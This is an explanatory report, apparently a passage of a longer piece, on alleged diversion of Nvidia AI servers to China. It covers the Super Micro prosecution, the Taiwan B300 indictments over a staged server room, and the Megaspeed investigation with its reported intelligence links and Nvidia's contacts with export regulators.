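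Nvidia has been criticised for missing warning signs about the buyer, and the size of the orders best supports this criticism. A server with eight H100 chips can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 9,000 of them would need around 90 megawatts, before cooling. A data centre of that size needs a large grid connection and months of construction. Anyone who looked for it in Thailand could have found out fairly quickly whether it existed.

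In Nvidia's defence, it was one step further from the buyer than Super Micro, a long-standing American customer that built servers with Nvidia's chips and sold them on. Super Micro had more information about Company-1 and more direct contact with it, and its compliance team did raise concerns. The public record does not show what Nvidia knew about Company-1 or whether it asked Super Micro about the end user. If it did ask, the reply may have come from the accused or from colleagues who relied on their false records.

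After the indictment, Nvidia told Gerut that compliance was a "top priority" and that it provides no service or support for diverted systems. In May it added that its due diligence had led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers.

Neither statement explains why the supply continued through nearly two years of orders from one buyer. If prosecutors are right, customers in China kept buying diverted servers even though the lack of support may make them less useful, since their owners must find repairs and updates elsewhere.

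The case does not seem to have damaged Super Micro's relations with Nvidia. In May 2026, Super Micro's chief executive, Charles Liang, told investors that the partnership remained strong, and its chief financial officer said suppliers had not changed the company's allocation, according to Al Bayan.

### The pleas and the trial date

Sun and Liaw both pleaded not guilty at first. On 8 October 2026, Sun changed his plea to guilty on four counts in federal court in Manhattan. Three matched the conspiracy charges from March, and the fourth was conspiracy to obstruct justice. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he pleaded guilty under a deal with prosecutors. The details of any promise to cooperate are not public. Sun's lawyer declined to comment. Sun is due to be sentenced on 8 September 2027.

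The plea settles Sun's guilt on those counts, but not Liaw's or Chang's. A jury is not allowed to treat one defendant's guilty plea as proof that another took part. Prosecutors could call Sun as a witness, and Liaw's lawyers could then argue that Sun was testifying in the hope of a shorter sentence.

Liaw maintains his not-guilty plea and is free on a $5 million bond. Judge Edgardo Ramos set his trial for 2 November 2026, and Tom's Hardware still reported that date after Sun's plea. It is unclear whether the trial opened then. Chang has not appeared in court, and prosecutors describe him as a fugitive.

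### Super Micro's account of itself

Super Micro is not a defendant. On the day of the arrests, it placed Liaw and Chang on leave, ended Sun's contract and said the alleged conduct broke its policies. A week later, Liang wrote to stakeholders that the three men had deceived the company. By then, Liaw had resigned from the board, and Super Micro had appointed an acting chief compliance officer.

In April, the independent directors announced an investigation into the alleged conduct and the wider trade compliance programme, with help from the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson and the consultancy AlixPartners. On the earnings call in May, before the investigation had finished, Liang said that nobody at the company apart from the three accused had been involved.

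In August, after the independent review, Super Micro announced the narrower conclusion that its *current* senior management had not known about the alleged scheme, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*. That statement does not cover former executives, including Liaw, or anyone below senior management. Tom's Hardware reports that Super Micro also dismissed several employees after the review. They may have broken company rules without knowing about any diversion, so the dismissals do not prove Liang wrong. Taiwan also charged two Super Micro employees that month in a separate case, according to PBS's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026).

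Super Micro's claim that its executives deceived it may not protect it from every penalty. BIS can impose many civil penalties without proving knowledge, and US courts can hold a company criminally responsible for what employees do in the course of their work if they act at least partly for its benefit. The sales to Company-1 brought Super Micro about $2.5 billion in revenue. The company could reply that its compliance team tried to stop some of the shipments and that the accused worked to thwart the team.

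In February 2026, BIS announced a $252 million civil penalty against Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, for illegally shipping $126 million worth of its products to China through a Korean subsidiary. That penalty gives some idea of the possible cost to Super Micro, which has been in trouble before over illegal deliveries to Iran. Super Micro's shareholders are now suing it, alleging that it concealed how much it depended on illicit sales to China.

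## Sales managers accused of clearing a false order: the Taiwan B300 case

Prosecutors in Taiwan have charged an Nvidia manager, two Super Micro managers and people at five other companies over a single order for 130 AI servers. The servers contained Nvidia's B300, a newer chip than those in the US cases. Prosecutors say the accused got a false buyer through every check on the sale, and 74 of the servers reached China before customs officers stopped the other 56. The case is separate from the US prosecution of Super Micro's co-founder, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations.

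On 24 August 2026, the Keelung District Prosecutors' Office indicted eight people over the exports and a ninth in a related case about money allegedly taken from a distributor, according to its statement, as reported by the Taipei Times (2026). News reports give different totals. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) counts eight people, while ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) counts nine. The authorities are also looking for the owner of Flying Tiger, the company that bought the servers. They had not indicted him when they announced the charges.

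The statement gave only surnames. UDN's *輝達、美超微爆內鬼！高階AI伺服器非法輸陸 8人起訴*, from a Taiwanese news site, lists the sentences that prosecutors want for the eight:

| Defendant | Job | Alleged part | Sentence sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang | Senior partner manager, Nvidia Taiwan | Obtained Nvidia's approval for the order | 5 years |
| Lin | Senior sales manager, Super Micro Taiwan | Told the buyer how the review worked | 5 years |
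| Wang | Senior sales manager, Super Micro Taiwan | Learned of the diversion and took a share | 5 years |
| Lu | General manager, Albatron (distributor) | Advanced the money and found a Chinese buyer | Leniency |
| Tsai | Project manager, Chief Telecom (data centres) | Helped stage a rented server room | 3 years |
| Chen | General manager, Flying Tiger (server trader) | Signed the false end-user statement | 3 years |
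| Head of Long Wins, also named Wang | Trader | Found another Chinese buyer | 5 years |
| Yu | Head of Chance See (customs clearance) | Exported the servers and falsified a permit application | 18 months |

Chang and Tsai deny the charges. Lu has confessed and cooperated, which is why prosecutors asked the court to be lenient with him.

### The approved-buyer list

Nvidia keeps a whitelist of companies that may buy servers with its most advanced chips, and Super Micro's Taiwan subsidiary will not sell B300 servers to anyone else. A company on the whitelist must still pass further checks on its order. But sales staff can treat it as a known customer, so whitelisting the wrong company may make the later checks less thorough.

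Flying Tiger's managers were allegedly already planning to resell servers when Nvidia approved the company. The owner and Chen set up a company in Japan in February 2025 as a "transit point" for smuggled hardware, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe*. They then got Flying Tiger onto the whitelist. Prosecutors have not identified how, so it is unclear what Nvidia's reviewers saw at this step or whether anyone inside Nvidia helped.

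Flying Tiger's line of business should have prompted questions. It traded in servers, but the rules for this sale prohibited resale, so it had to claim that it wanted 130 servers for its own use. A trader could plausibly start renting out computing power, but a reviewer could have asked who the customers would be.

Flying Tiger may also have turned to China because it wanted to stay on the list. After it received the first two servers, its original buyer could not pay. UDN reports that the company feared losing its approved status if it failed to complete the order, and that it turned to Chinese buyers through Albatron.

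### The end-user statement and the money

On 8 September 2025, Chen allegedly completed Super Micro's declaration form. According to UDN's *高階AI伺服器非法輸出案起訴8人 美超微未涉案協理「因拿封口費」成被告*, he declared that Flying Tiger was the end user, would install the servers in Taiwan in a room rented from Chief Telecom, and would not re-export them to parties under US sanctions. Lin had allegedly explained Super Micro's review process beforehand so that Flying Tiger could prepare the right documents.

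Super Micro also checks where a buyer's money comes from. Flying Tiger ordered through Albatron, an established Super Micro distributor with shares listed in Taiwan, and Albatron advanced the money. A reviewer checking the payment would have seen a familiar public company. Prosecutors say that Flying Tiger could not afford the order, that the money came from a Chinese entity and that Chang hid both facts, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case*. If a reviewer had asked how Flying Tiger would repay Albatron, they might have discovered the Chinese source of the money before any server left the factory.

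### The visit to the server room

For an order of eight or more servers, Nvidia and Super Micro must send sales staff and technicians to see where the buyer will install them. The visit to Chief Telecom took place on 10 September, two days after the date of Chen's declaration. Chang, Lin and Lu attended, along with staff from the two companies' Taiwan offices whom prosecutors describe as unaware of the scheme. UDN reports that the head of Long Wins also attended, which is odd because the same article says he learned from Wang months later that there were servers for sale.

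The visitors saw a working data centre, and Tsai had allegedly helped make it look as though Flying Tiger was renting part of it. Flying Tiger presented a price quotation from Chief Telecom as its lease. A quotation shows only that someone asked what the space would cost, and anyone who read the document carefully could have noticed the difference. Prosecutors say that Chang knew it was only a quotation and said nothing.

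Even with a genuine lease, the space could not have run the servers. The site lacked the racks, power and network bandwidth for 130 of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, which relays a report by the Taiwanese newspaper Digitimes. A server with eight B300 chips can draw about 14 kilowatts, so the whole order would have needed about 1.8 megawatts, not counting cooling. A technician could have compared that figure with the power supply to Flying Tiger's part of the building.

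It is unclear why the honest visitors didn't object. They may have assumed Chang or Lin had already checked the capacity. They may also have expected Flying Tiger to rent more space later, since it would receive only two servers at first.

### Head-office approval

The sale needed approval from both companies' Taiwan offices and American headquarters. Staff in the United States had to rely on what their colleagues in Taiwan told them about the site. Chang allegedly told Nvidia executives that the inspection was complete and asked them to approve the order. According to UDN's *營造假機房…高階AI伺服器非法轉賣 內神通外鬼撈6億*, he did so before the review had finished. Super Micro then agreed to sell all 130 servers.

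Chang's statement may have been partly true, because a visit had taken place. The more serious allegation is that he left out what he knew about the lease, the space and the money. An executive who received his message would have had no reason to ask about a quotation.

Like the two inspections of Company-1 in the US case, the four approvals were not independent, because they all depended on the same visit. The companies' checks on one another also failed if, as prosecutors allege, people at several companies were colluding. Super Micro relied on Albatron, where Lu was general manager, to check the money. The inspection relied on Chief Telecom, where Tsai managed the project, and Nvidia's headquarters relied on Chang. An honest answer from Lu, Tsai or Chang might have stopped the sale. Tsai could have told the visitors that Flying Tiger had not signed a lease.

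Super Micro could have checked again before it delivered the last batch of servers. It supplied the servers in batches of two, 64 and 64 between January and March 2026, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *串谋走私AI服务器至大陆 台起诉英伟达美超微员工等九人*. By the end of February, the first 66 had allegedly left Taiwan, 16 of them directly for China and 50 through Indonesia. Anyone who then visited Chief Telecom before the March delivery would have found none of them there. Eight servers from the last batch later allegedly reached China through Japan and Hong Kong.

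### Who was paid

The biggest known profit went to Flying Tiger's owner and Chen, who prosecutors say made $21,205,531 from the 74 servers after paying for them. That is about $287,000 per server, slightly more than the full price of an H100 server in the Lui case.

The two Super Micro managers allegedly received performance bonuses of about $63,000 and $84,000, with the larger going to Wang, according to UDN. Together, the bonuses equal about 0.7 per cent of Flying Tiger's profit. They were for completing the order, so they apparently came from Super Micro's own sales incentives, and the company may have paid its managers for a sale that broke its rules. Lu expected a bonus of NT$6 million (about $190,000) from Albatron but had received only about $5,000. Press accounts of the indictment mention no payment to Chang, so his alleged motive is unclear.

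Wang allegedly joined the scheme after discovering it. A Chinese customer had asked the head of Long Wins about servers, and the head of Long Wins asked his friend Wang. UDN reports that Wang searched Super Micro's internal system, saw that Albatron had servers available and worked out that Lin was selling them to China. He then allegedly used this knowledge to demand that Lin let him sell part of the allocation. Long Wins's customer eventually received 34 of the 74 servers.

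In UDN's other, milder account, Wang hinted that he knew, and Lin gave him a share of the profits as "hush money" to avoid exposure. Either way, Wang is accused of profiting from information he should have reported. But if he made the demand, Lin was also an insider under pressure, since he gave up part of the deal under threat of exposure. The size of any share beyond Wang's bonus is not public. The evidence for what he knew is not public either, and a hint may be hard to prove without a message or a witness.

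If this account is right, Super Micro's records contained enough to make a sales manager suspicious. Flying Tiger had declared that it would use the servers itself, so Albatron should have had none to sell. A compliance officer who ran the same search could have asked about the servers.

The case also involves an alleged fraud inside Albatron. Ho, the ninth defendant, is a friend of Lin's who runs a small electronics company. Between January and April 2026, he allegedly issued Albatron four invoices for wiring and configuring the B300 servers, work his company never did. Albatron lost about NT$39.16 million (roughly $1.25 million). Tom's Hardware reports that Ho turned himself in and confessed, and that the participants divided the money. Lin's share could have been much larger than his bonus, but press accounts do not give the amount.

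### Bribery, kickbacks and breach of trust

Bribery means giving someone a benefit in return for misusing their position. A kickback is a bribe in which part of the money from a deal goes back to the person who steered the business. Breach of trust is broader. Under Taiwan's Criminal Code, a person who manages another's affairs commits it if they violate their duties, for unlawful gain or to cause harm, and this damages the other party's interests. The gain can go to somebody else, so prosecutors don't have to show that anyone paid the person.

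The eight defendants face charges of breach of trust and forgery, but not bribery. Taiwan's general bribery offences concern public officials, so prosecutors usually treat corrupt payments to company staff as breach of trust. Prosecutors therefore include the "hush money" in their account of Wang but do not charge it as a separate offence.

The Albatron invoices come closest to a kickback, because money from the deal allegedly went to people who had arranged it. Lin, Lu and Ho face an additional charge, with Albatron as the alleged victim. The Korea Times' *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* (2026) calls this charge embezzlement. Focus Taiwan more precisely calls it aggravated breach of trust under the Securities and Exchange Act, an offence aimed at managers and directors of public companies.

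The charges over the exports name Nvidia and Super Micro as the alleged victims. Prosecutors say the scheme damaged the companies' reputations and share prices, and left them owing customers compensation when closer inspection of their products delayed deliveries. Treating the companies as victims lets Taiwan prosecute the scheme without enforcing American export law, although its government plans to align its controls with those of the United States. It also requires prosecutors to prove what duties Chang owed to Nvidia, and Nvidia disputes that he breached those duties.

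### How an export permit exposed the scheme

When Yu tried to send the last 56 servers to a company in Japan, Taiwanese customs officers noticed something wrong and demanded a permit for strategic high-tech goods, which the economy ministry's trade agency issues. Yu allegedly used parts of Super Micro's web pages to make a false attachment for the application. The case came to light before the agency issued a permit, and the servers stayed in Taiwan.

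Nvidia's and Super Micro's reviewers had asked whether Flying Tiger would use the servers in Taiwan, and the accused had prepared evidence that it would. The permit application brought in an agency that had no stake in the sale and had not taken part in the earlier checks. The application also contradicted Super Micro's end-user statement, in which Flying Tiger had promised to install the same servers at Chief Telecom. Comparing the two documents would have exposed the lie, but the agency had no obvious reason to have a copy of the statement. Press accounts do not explain how the other 74 servers left without the same demand.

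UDN gives two accounts of how the scheme was discovered. In one, coast guard officers found Yu's false export papers by chance while investigating a drug-smuggling case. In the other, the falsified permit application exposed the scheme. Both could be true if the demand for a permit held up the servers while investigators were already looking at Yu.

Investigators then worked back towards the manufacturers. On 20 May 2026 they searched 12 places and detained Yu, Chen and the head of Long Wins. *輝達晶片高階AI伺服器遭偽報出口中國！ 3業者遭基檢聲押禁見* (林, 2026) describes the case at that stage as one about forged export documents, with no manufacturer's employee among the suspects. On 29 June they searched Super Micro's regional headquarters, Albatron and Chief Telecom (王, *輝達晶片伺服器銷中港澳 檢搜美超微等3公司聲押3人*, 2026). They reached Chang on 24 July, and his detention brought the number of people detained to seven (TechNews, *內鬼抓到了！涉嫌走私輝達高階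 AI 晶片至中國，輝達經理羈押禁見*, 2026).

### The companies' replies and the court hearings

Taiwan has not accused Nvidia or Super Micro of wrongdoing. Days after the May seizure, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said his company was "rigorous" in explaining the rules and that Super Micro needed to improve its checks. Super Micro replied that its policies matched those of companies like Nvidia and called for industry-wide solutions. In these statements, neither company addressed the weakness in the inspection that staff from both had attended.

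After the indictment, Super Micro said its cooperation with the authorities had led to the arrests of its two former employees. The cooperation may have helped, but Tom's Hardware notes that Taiwanese prosecutors, not Super Micro's own audit, uncovered the sales channel. Flying Tiger and Albatron did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

Nvidia has defended Chang, telling Bloomberg in November that it had investigated thoroughly and found "no indication that our employee knew of the alleged diversion effort". It had also told Taiwanese political officials that it disagreed with the charges, according to people familiar with the matter. The officials replied that they had no role in the proceedings. The prosecutors responded that Chang was the central figure in releasing the servers, according to UDN's *涉轉賣高階伺服器案輝達喊冤 基檢：輝達台灣張姓經理是放行核心人物*. Nvidia can see its own emails and approval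 records, so its finding deserves some weight, but the company also has an interest in showing that its staff were not involved.

The Keelung District Court held its first preparatory hearing in October. Chang said the charges rested on a misunderstanding of his job, according to UDN's *走私高階伺服器轉賣大陸案開庭 輝達經理喊冤：有一定程序非我說了算*. He said the approval followed a set procedure and many decisions were not his alone. That is a reasonable point, since the sale needed four offices to agree, but it does not address the claim that he withheld information from the people who made those decisions.

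Nvidia's attitude to buyers who lack data-centre space may help Chang. Huang had repeatedly said that the company favoured customers who could use its products immediately. But when Bloomberg asked about other buyers that allegedly lacked the space, Nvidia called a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country an opportunity, "not a 'red flag' to be feared". Chang's lawyers could argue that a manager who approved a buyer with too little space was following company policy. That argument would be weaker if prosecutors could prove that he also knew the lease was only a quotation and that the money came from China.

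Tsai denied guilt at the second hearing, in November. UDN's *涉轉賣高階伺服器案…法院昨開庭 被告否認犯罪、檢控隱匿* reports that he compared Chief Telecom's role to a landlord's and said customers in the industry often move their servers. A landlord would not normally be responsible for where a tenant's equipment went. However, Tsai is charged with helping Flying Tiger pose as a tenant before any servers had arrived.

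## Suspected recruitment by an intelligence service: the Megaspeed case

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, and became Nvidia's biggest customer in the region. Since 2024, the US government has been investigating whether Megaspeed sent Nvidia chips to China. In late 2026, newspapers reported that US officials believed China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency, had recruited a Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang. She had a close personal relationship with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who is not related to her. By early December, neither the United States nor Singapore had announced charges against her or the company.

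The managers accused in the Super Micro and Taiwan cases allegedly had to get particular orders past their colleagues. A chief executive has much wider influence because he can shape which customers his company favours and what it tells governments about export rules. But the evidence of spying in this case comes almost entirely from unnamed officials, so it should be kept separate from what governments, companies and witnesses have put on record.

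### The public record

Megaspeed grew out of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing company, and took its current name in March 2023. Alice Huang became its controlling shareholder that month, according to Știrile ProTV, which cites C4ADS, a Washington research group that studied the company's filings. She gave up formal leadership near the end of the year. C4ADS believes she remained "practically in control", according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed investigates Alice Huang links as Jensen Huang faces Congress*. Megaspeed says she left her executive role in August 2025.

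On 16 November 2026, the Commerce and Justice departments published a joint statement with their own timeline of the case. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) follows that timeline closely. Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024 after its monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officials did an end-use check at the company and interviewed its chief executive, whom Business Today identifies as Alice Huang. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month. The Justice Department then took the lead in the criminal investigation. The departments did not disclose what the agents found.

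Jensen Huang told employees on 8 November 2026 that he had been unfaithful to his wife, without naming anyone. The same day, Nvidia's board announced an independent investigation into whether a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. At that early stage, the board saw "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised national security or the company's secrets, according to a Wall Street Journal account in the Hindustan Times. Huang resigned on 12 November. The board voted unanimously on 23 November to reinstate him after President Trump lobbied for his return, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed*. Press accounts of the vote do not mention any findings from the investigation.

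BIS also filed a rule that day to add Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. The agency cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion but did not claim that diversion had happened, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Alibaba called the listing of its Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, a mistake, according to Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens*. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and that reports about its supply chain lack verifiable evidence. It has hired outside lawyers to investigate.

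Congress began taking testimony on 1 December, when two House committees questioned Jensen Huang under oath for nearly 12 hours. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, testified the next day. At a public Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). A year earlier, he had told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. He told senators that the earlier statement reflected the company's investigations at the time, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. He also testified that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips.

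KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that the Justice Department has sent Nvidia subpoenas in its smuggling investigations, but that a person familiar with the matter said investigators did not view the company as a target. It also reports that the House Intelligence Committee asked Huang to attend a classified hearing on 9 December, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was due to testify to the Senate committee in private on 17 December.

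### Did the sales ban stop the shipments?

The joint statement, Nvidia and Jensen Huang all date the sales ban to June 2025. But Teter testified that he ordered it in October 2025, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). He may have been describing a second instruction, or the committee's Republican majority may have shortened his answer in its summary.

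Hardware may have continued to reach Megaspeed's group. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, received large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after June 2025. Nvidia says it prohibited all sales and shipments, and that Commerce Department officials later permitted it to send parts and replacement components.

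Nvidia sells many of its chips through server manufacturers, so a ban works only if those manufacturers know about it. Teter told the House committees that Nvidia may not have told the manufacturers that it had blocked companies in Alice Huang's network. If Nvidia also didn't tell them about the 2025 ban, a manufacturer could have supplied Speedmatrix in good faith, without anyone at Nvidia helping the customer.

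Teter also indicated that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips (about six servers' worth) as a sign of smuggling. Such a gap can have an innocent explanation at a large data centre, but it would have been worth asking about at a company already under investigation.

Chinese companies may also have used Megaspeed's chips without moving them. Reports have linked its computing services to Alibaba. Until November 2026, the rules on renting chips located abroad to Chinese customers were unclear. Culper Research, an investment firm, alleged in May 2026 that Alibaba-linked money had reached Megaspeed through intermediaries. It pointed to $2.9 billion in refundable deposits from an undisclosed source on Megaspeed's 2024 balance sheet. Culper stood to gain if Nvidia's shares fell, and nobody has independently confirmed its allegations, according to Outlook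 India.

### What unnamed officials have reported

The New York Times reported that US intelligence agencies had concluded that Alice Huang was an asset of China's Ministry of State Security. An asset is someone who secretly works for an intelligence agency without being one of its officers. According to Outlook India's summary, US officials believed the effort could have been intended to obtain information about advanced American chips and to influence Nvidia to support wider Chinese access to its technology. China's Foreign Ministry called the claims unsubstantiated and a smear. The Wall Street Journal said it could not reach Huang.

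Other news organisations described the suspicion more cautiously. The Journal wrote that the government had concluded she was "likely" sending information to Chinese intelligence, while WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) refers only to contact with a Chinese spy agency. These claims differ because an executive with business in China could have had contact with the ministry without working for it, and she might have had little choice about answering its questions.

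The underlying evidence is secret. According to a CNN report cited by MeriTalk, US agencies found signs of an affair in intercepted communications, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio then alerted other senior officials in a classified memo. Signs of an affair do not show that she passed anything on.

The Journal also reported that authorities in Singapore and Taiwan had put Alice Huang under physical surveillance. It said officials involved suspected that Chinese intelligence recruited her only after learning of her relationship with Jensen Huang. If that is right, a background check when the two met at an Nvidia event in March 2024 might have found nothing, because she had not yet been recruited.

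On 31 October 2026, Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs confirmed that the investigation into Megaspeed was continuing, but said Singaporean authorities had not investigated Alice Huang over alleged intelligence links. The day before, the police had described their inquiry as one into "suspected breaches of our domestic laws", as quoted in International Business Times' *Megaspeed International*. Bloomberg reported that Singapore police had questioned Huang in 2025 and stopped her leaving the country. This is compatible with the ministry's denial, since the police may have been asking about the company's purchases.

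### Whether investigators concluded that she was a spy

Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had not concluded whether Alice Huang was a spy, according to the CNN report that MeriTalk cites. CNN also reported that US officials disagreed about the evidence that Chinese intelligence had recruited her.

Blanche's statement and the New York Times report may both be accurate. Intelligence agencies can judge something likely from intercepts and informants, while prosecutors need evidence that they can show a court and that proves a crime beyond reasonable doubt. But the recruitment remains an allegation until someone with access to the evidence states it publicly and explains the basis for it.

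### Nvidia's contact with BIS

Nvidia's outreach to the agency investigating its customer is better documented, because Teter has described it under oath. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, he learned by email in 2025 of a meeting between Jensen Huang, Alice Huang, a Megaspeed lawyer and two senior Nvidia executives, Jay Puri and Raymond Teh. They discussed the Singapore government's investigation into Alice Huang. Teter understood that the Nvidia executives wanted him to "find out what's going on" with Megaspeed.

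Teter spoke to Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer, "probably" within days. Shortly afterwards he contacted Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, who directed him to enforcement officials. He asked them about the Megaspeed investigation, and they replied that it would be "highly unusual" to give him information about an ongoing case.

What happened next inside BIS is disputed. Bloomberg's sources, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*, date Teter's call to late summer 2025. They say BIS staff had to send every request for Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval first in the following weeks, a restriction that applied to no other chipmaker. Managers also allegedly told staff not to mention Megaspeed or Speedmatrix in external communications. This could have hurt the investigation by making it difficult for agents to ask freight forwarders or banks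 about either company.

BIS replied that it "conducts all enforcement strictly by the book". Bloomberg's own account provides some support for this. One employee declined a meeting with Teter, and when staff forwarded Teter's complaint to Kessler, he told them to continue handling the case by the book. Kessler might have centralised contact with Nvidia because its lawyer had begun approaching his staff directly.

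The Justice Department's role can also be read in two ways. The Journal's sources say the department took control shortly after Teter's approach, partly because officials feared that Kessler's contact with Nvidia had tainted the investigation. The joint statement says only that Justice took the lead after the June check. Justice often leads once a BIS inquiry becomes criminal, so the handover alone does not show that anything had gone wrong. Bloomberg's sources say Justice asked BIS in late 2025 to pause its work, although the sources thought BIS had enough evidence to go further.

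BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List 17 months after the end-use check, and only once the affair was public. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Commerce of ignoring reports that Megaspeed was moving Nvidia technology to China, according to AFP's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports following Nvidia scandal* (2026). Improper influence could explain the delay, but so could prosecutors asking BIS to hold off while they built a criminal case. BIS's internal messages from autumn 2025 would help decide between these explanations.

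Nvidia says it has to resolve any red flags when customers request shipments, service or support, and that this can include asking agencies whether they need more information. BIS's guidance does tell sellers to raise unresolved concerns with the agency. But Bloomberg's sources say that Teter asked whether BIS was involved in Alice Huang's detention in Singapore. The answer would be more obviously useful to her than to a compliance officer deciding on a shipment.

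Nvidia says Teter did not know about the affair when he called Kessler. When later asked whether Jensen Huang had wanted him to contact the government as a favour to Alice Huang, Teter said one "must consider the possibility". If it was a favour, Teter was a deceived insider who used his standing with the regulator in good faith for a purpose his chief executive had kept from him.

### What access to a senior executive could yield

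In intelligence work, "cultivation" means building a relationship with a person who may later be useful. The person does not have to know they are being cultivated, and the officer or asset may never ask them for a secret. Senior executives are hard to protect from cultivation because meeting customers is part of their job and the employees who might object work for them. A company that has promised to spend billions of dollars also has ordinary business reasons to befriend its supplier's chief executive, so drinks at a trade show look the same whether the motive is business or cultivation.

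The most obvious benefit of such access is information. A chief executive knows about future products, supply and customers, and Jensen Huang also advised Trump on AI policy. There is public evidence that Alice Huang had an opportunity to take information. Jensen Huang told House members that she had "unmonitored access to his devices in China" at least once, according to the lawmakers' statement in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s top lawyer Tim Teter heads into lawmakers’ grilling on compliance*. He had taken his own laptop and phone to China, while Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, normally used loaner devices there, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026).

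There is no public evidence that anyone took anything, and Jensen Huang testified that he had no reason to believe anyone had. In his prepared remarks, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026), he said he did not believe he had ever given Alice Huang sensitive or confidential information. But someone could copy a phone's contents without its owner noticing. Jensen Huang also told the committees that he had regularly deleted correspondence on messaging apps, so investigators may have less to examine.

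Information about the investigation could have been just as valuable. Megaspeed could not expect BIS to tell it how a case against it was going, but Nvidia could ask, as an important company with a legitimate interest in compliance. If BIS had answered Teter and Nvidia had passed the answer on to Megaspeed, Megaspeed would have learned what investigators knew. In the exchange Teter described, the enforcement officials prevented this by refusing to answer.

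A second possible benefit is favourable allocation, meaning more chips or earlier delivery than other customers get. Trade records cited by the New York Times show Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate buying at least $4.8 billion worth of equipment containing Nvidia technology between June 2024 and February 2026, nearly twice what Company-1 spent with Super Micro. But there is no public evidence that Jensen Huang arranged this. According to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, Alice Huang had already committed to buying $2 billion worth of Nvidia processors before she joined him at a gathering in Taipei in June 2024. The size of the order could explain why he paid attention to her.

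The sales ban is evidence against favouritism, at least from mid-2025. Teter testified that he ordered it, and Huang told senators he learned of it only "sometime later". If so, a subordinate stopped sales to Megaspeed without asking the chief executive. Allocation records from 2024 and early 2025 could show whether Megaspeed was supplied ahead of other customers before then.

The third possibility, influence on the rules, would make diversion unnecessary. If a government permits a sale, the exporter needs no front company or dummy server, and inspectors doing an end-use check will find the chips where they are supposed to be. They cannot detect the influence, so uncovering it depends on knowing who advised the officials and whose interests the advisers represented.

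Nvidia has lobbied openly for wider sales to China. In the summer of 2025, Huang and his lobbyists urged the State Department to approve exports of the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. A few days later, after Huang met Trump, the administration agreed in return for 15 per cent of the revenue from sales in China. But in October 2025, Rubio and Lutnick persuaded Trump not to offer China a newer generation of Nvidia chips.

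None of this is evidence of Chinese influence over Jensen Huang. Nvidia earns more when it can sell to China, so he had a strong commercial reason to hold these views whether or not Alice Huang encouraged them. To show that she influenced him, investigators would need more specific evidence, such as a proposal that came from her or a position he changed against Nvidia's interests.

The evidence is better that Chinese companies influenced the rules without a spy. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Teter testified that Kessler sent him proposed national security conditions for H200 sales to China around early 2026. Teter shared them with Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu to assist Kessler. The companies suggested edits, and Teter combined their views and, at Kessler's request, presented them on a call with US agencies. The companies also asked Nvidia to sell through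 Maginfra and New Matrix, two firms that reports describe as Chinese fronts.

The committee's majority describes this as Chinese military companies helping to write American security conditions. That may be too strong, since officials often consult industry on whether conditions are workable, and the published summary does not show which edits were adopted. But a supplier that would profit from the sales gave officials the views of the companies they were trying to restrict. The summary does not connect Alice Huang with these discussions.

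While Jensen Huang was in Beijing in May 2026, she approached a group of Nvidia employees about a job in government affairs in China, according to the committee. Daily Sabah's *Nvidia lawyer says alleged Chinese spy sought job at chipmaker* reports instead that she asked Huang himself. She didn't get the job. If the ministry had recruited her by then, hiring her would have placed an insider in the team that dealt with officials in China. But she had left Megaspeed nine months earlier and may simply have wanted work.

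### The missing warning

US agencies sometimes give a defensive briefing, a warning to someone who may be the target of foreign intelligence. Jensen Huang testified that he never received one about Alice Huang and that he did not believe she was a spy. An Nvidia spokesman had already said that intelligence officials gave Jensen Huang no such warning. The published accounts include no government claim that he was warned.

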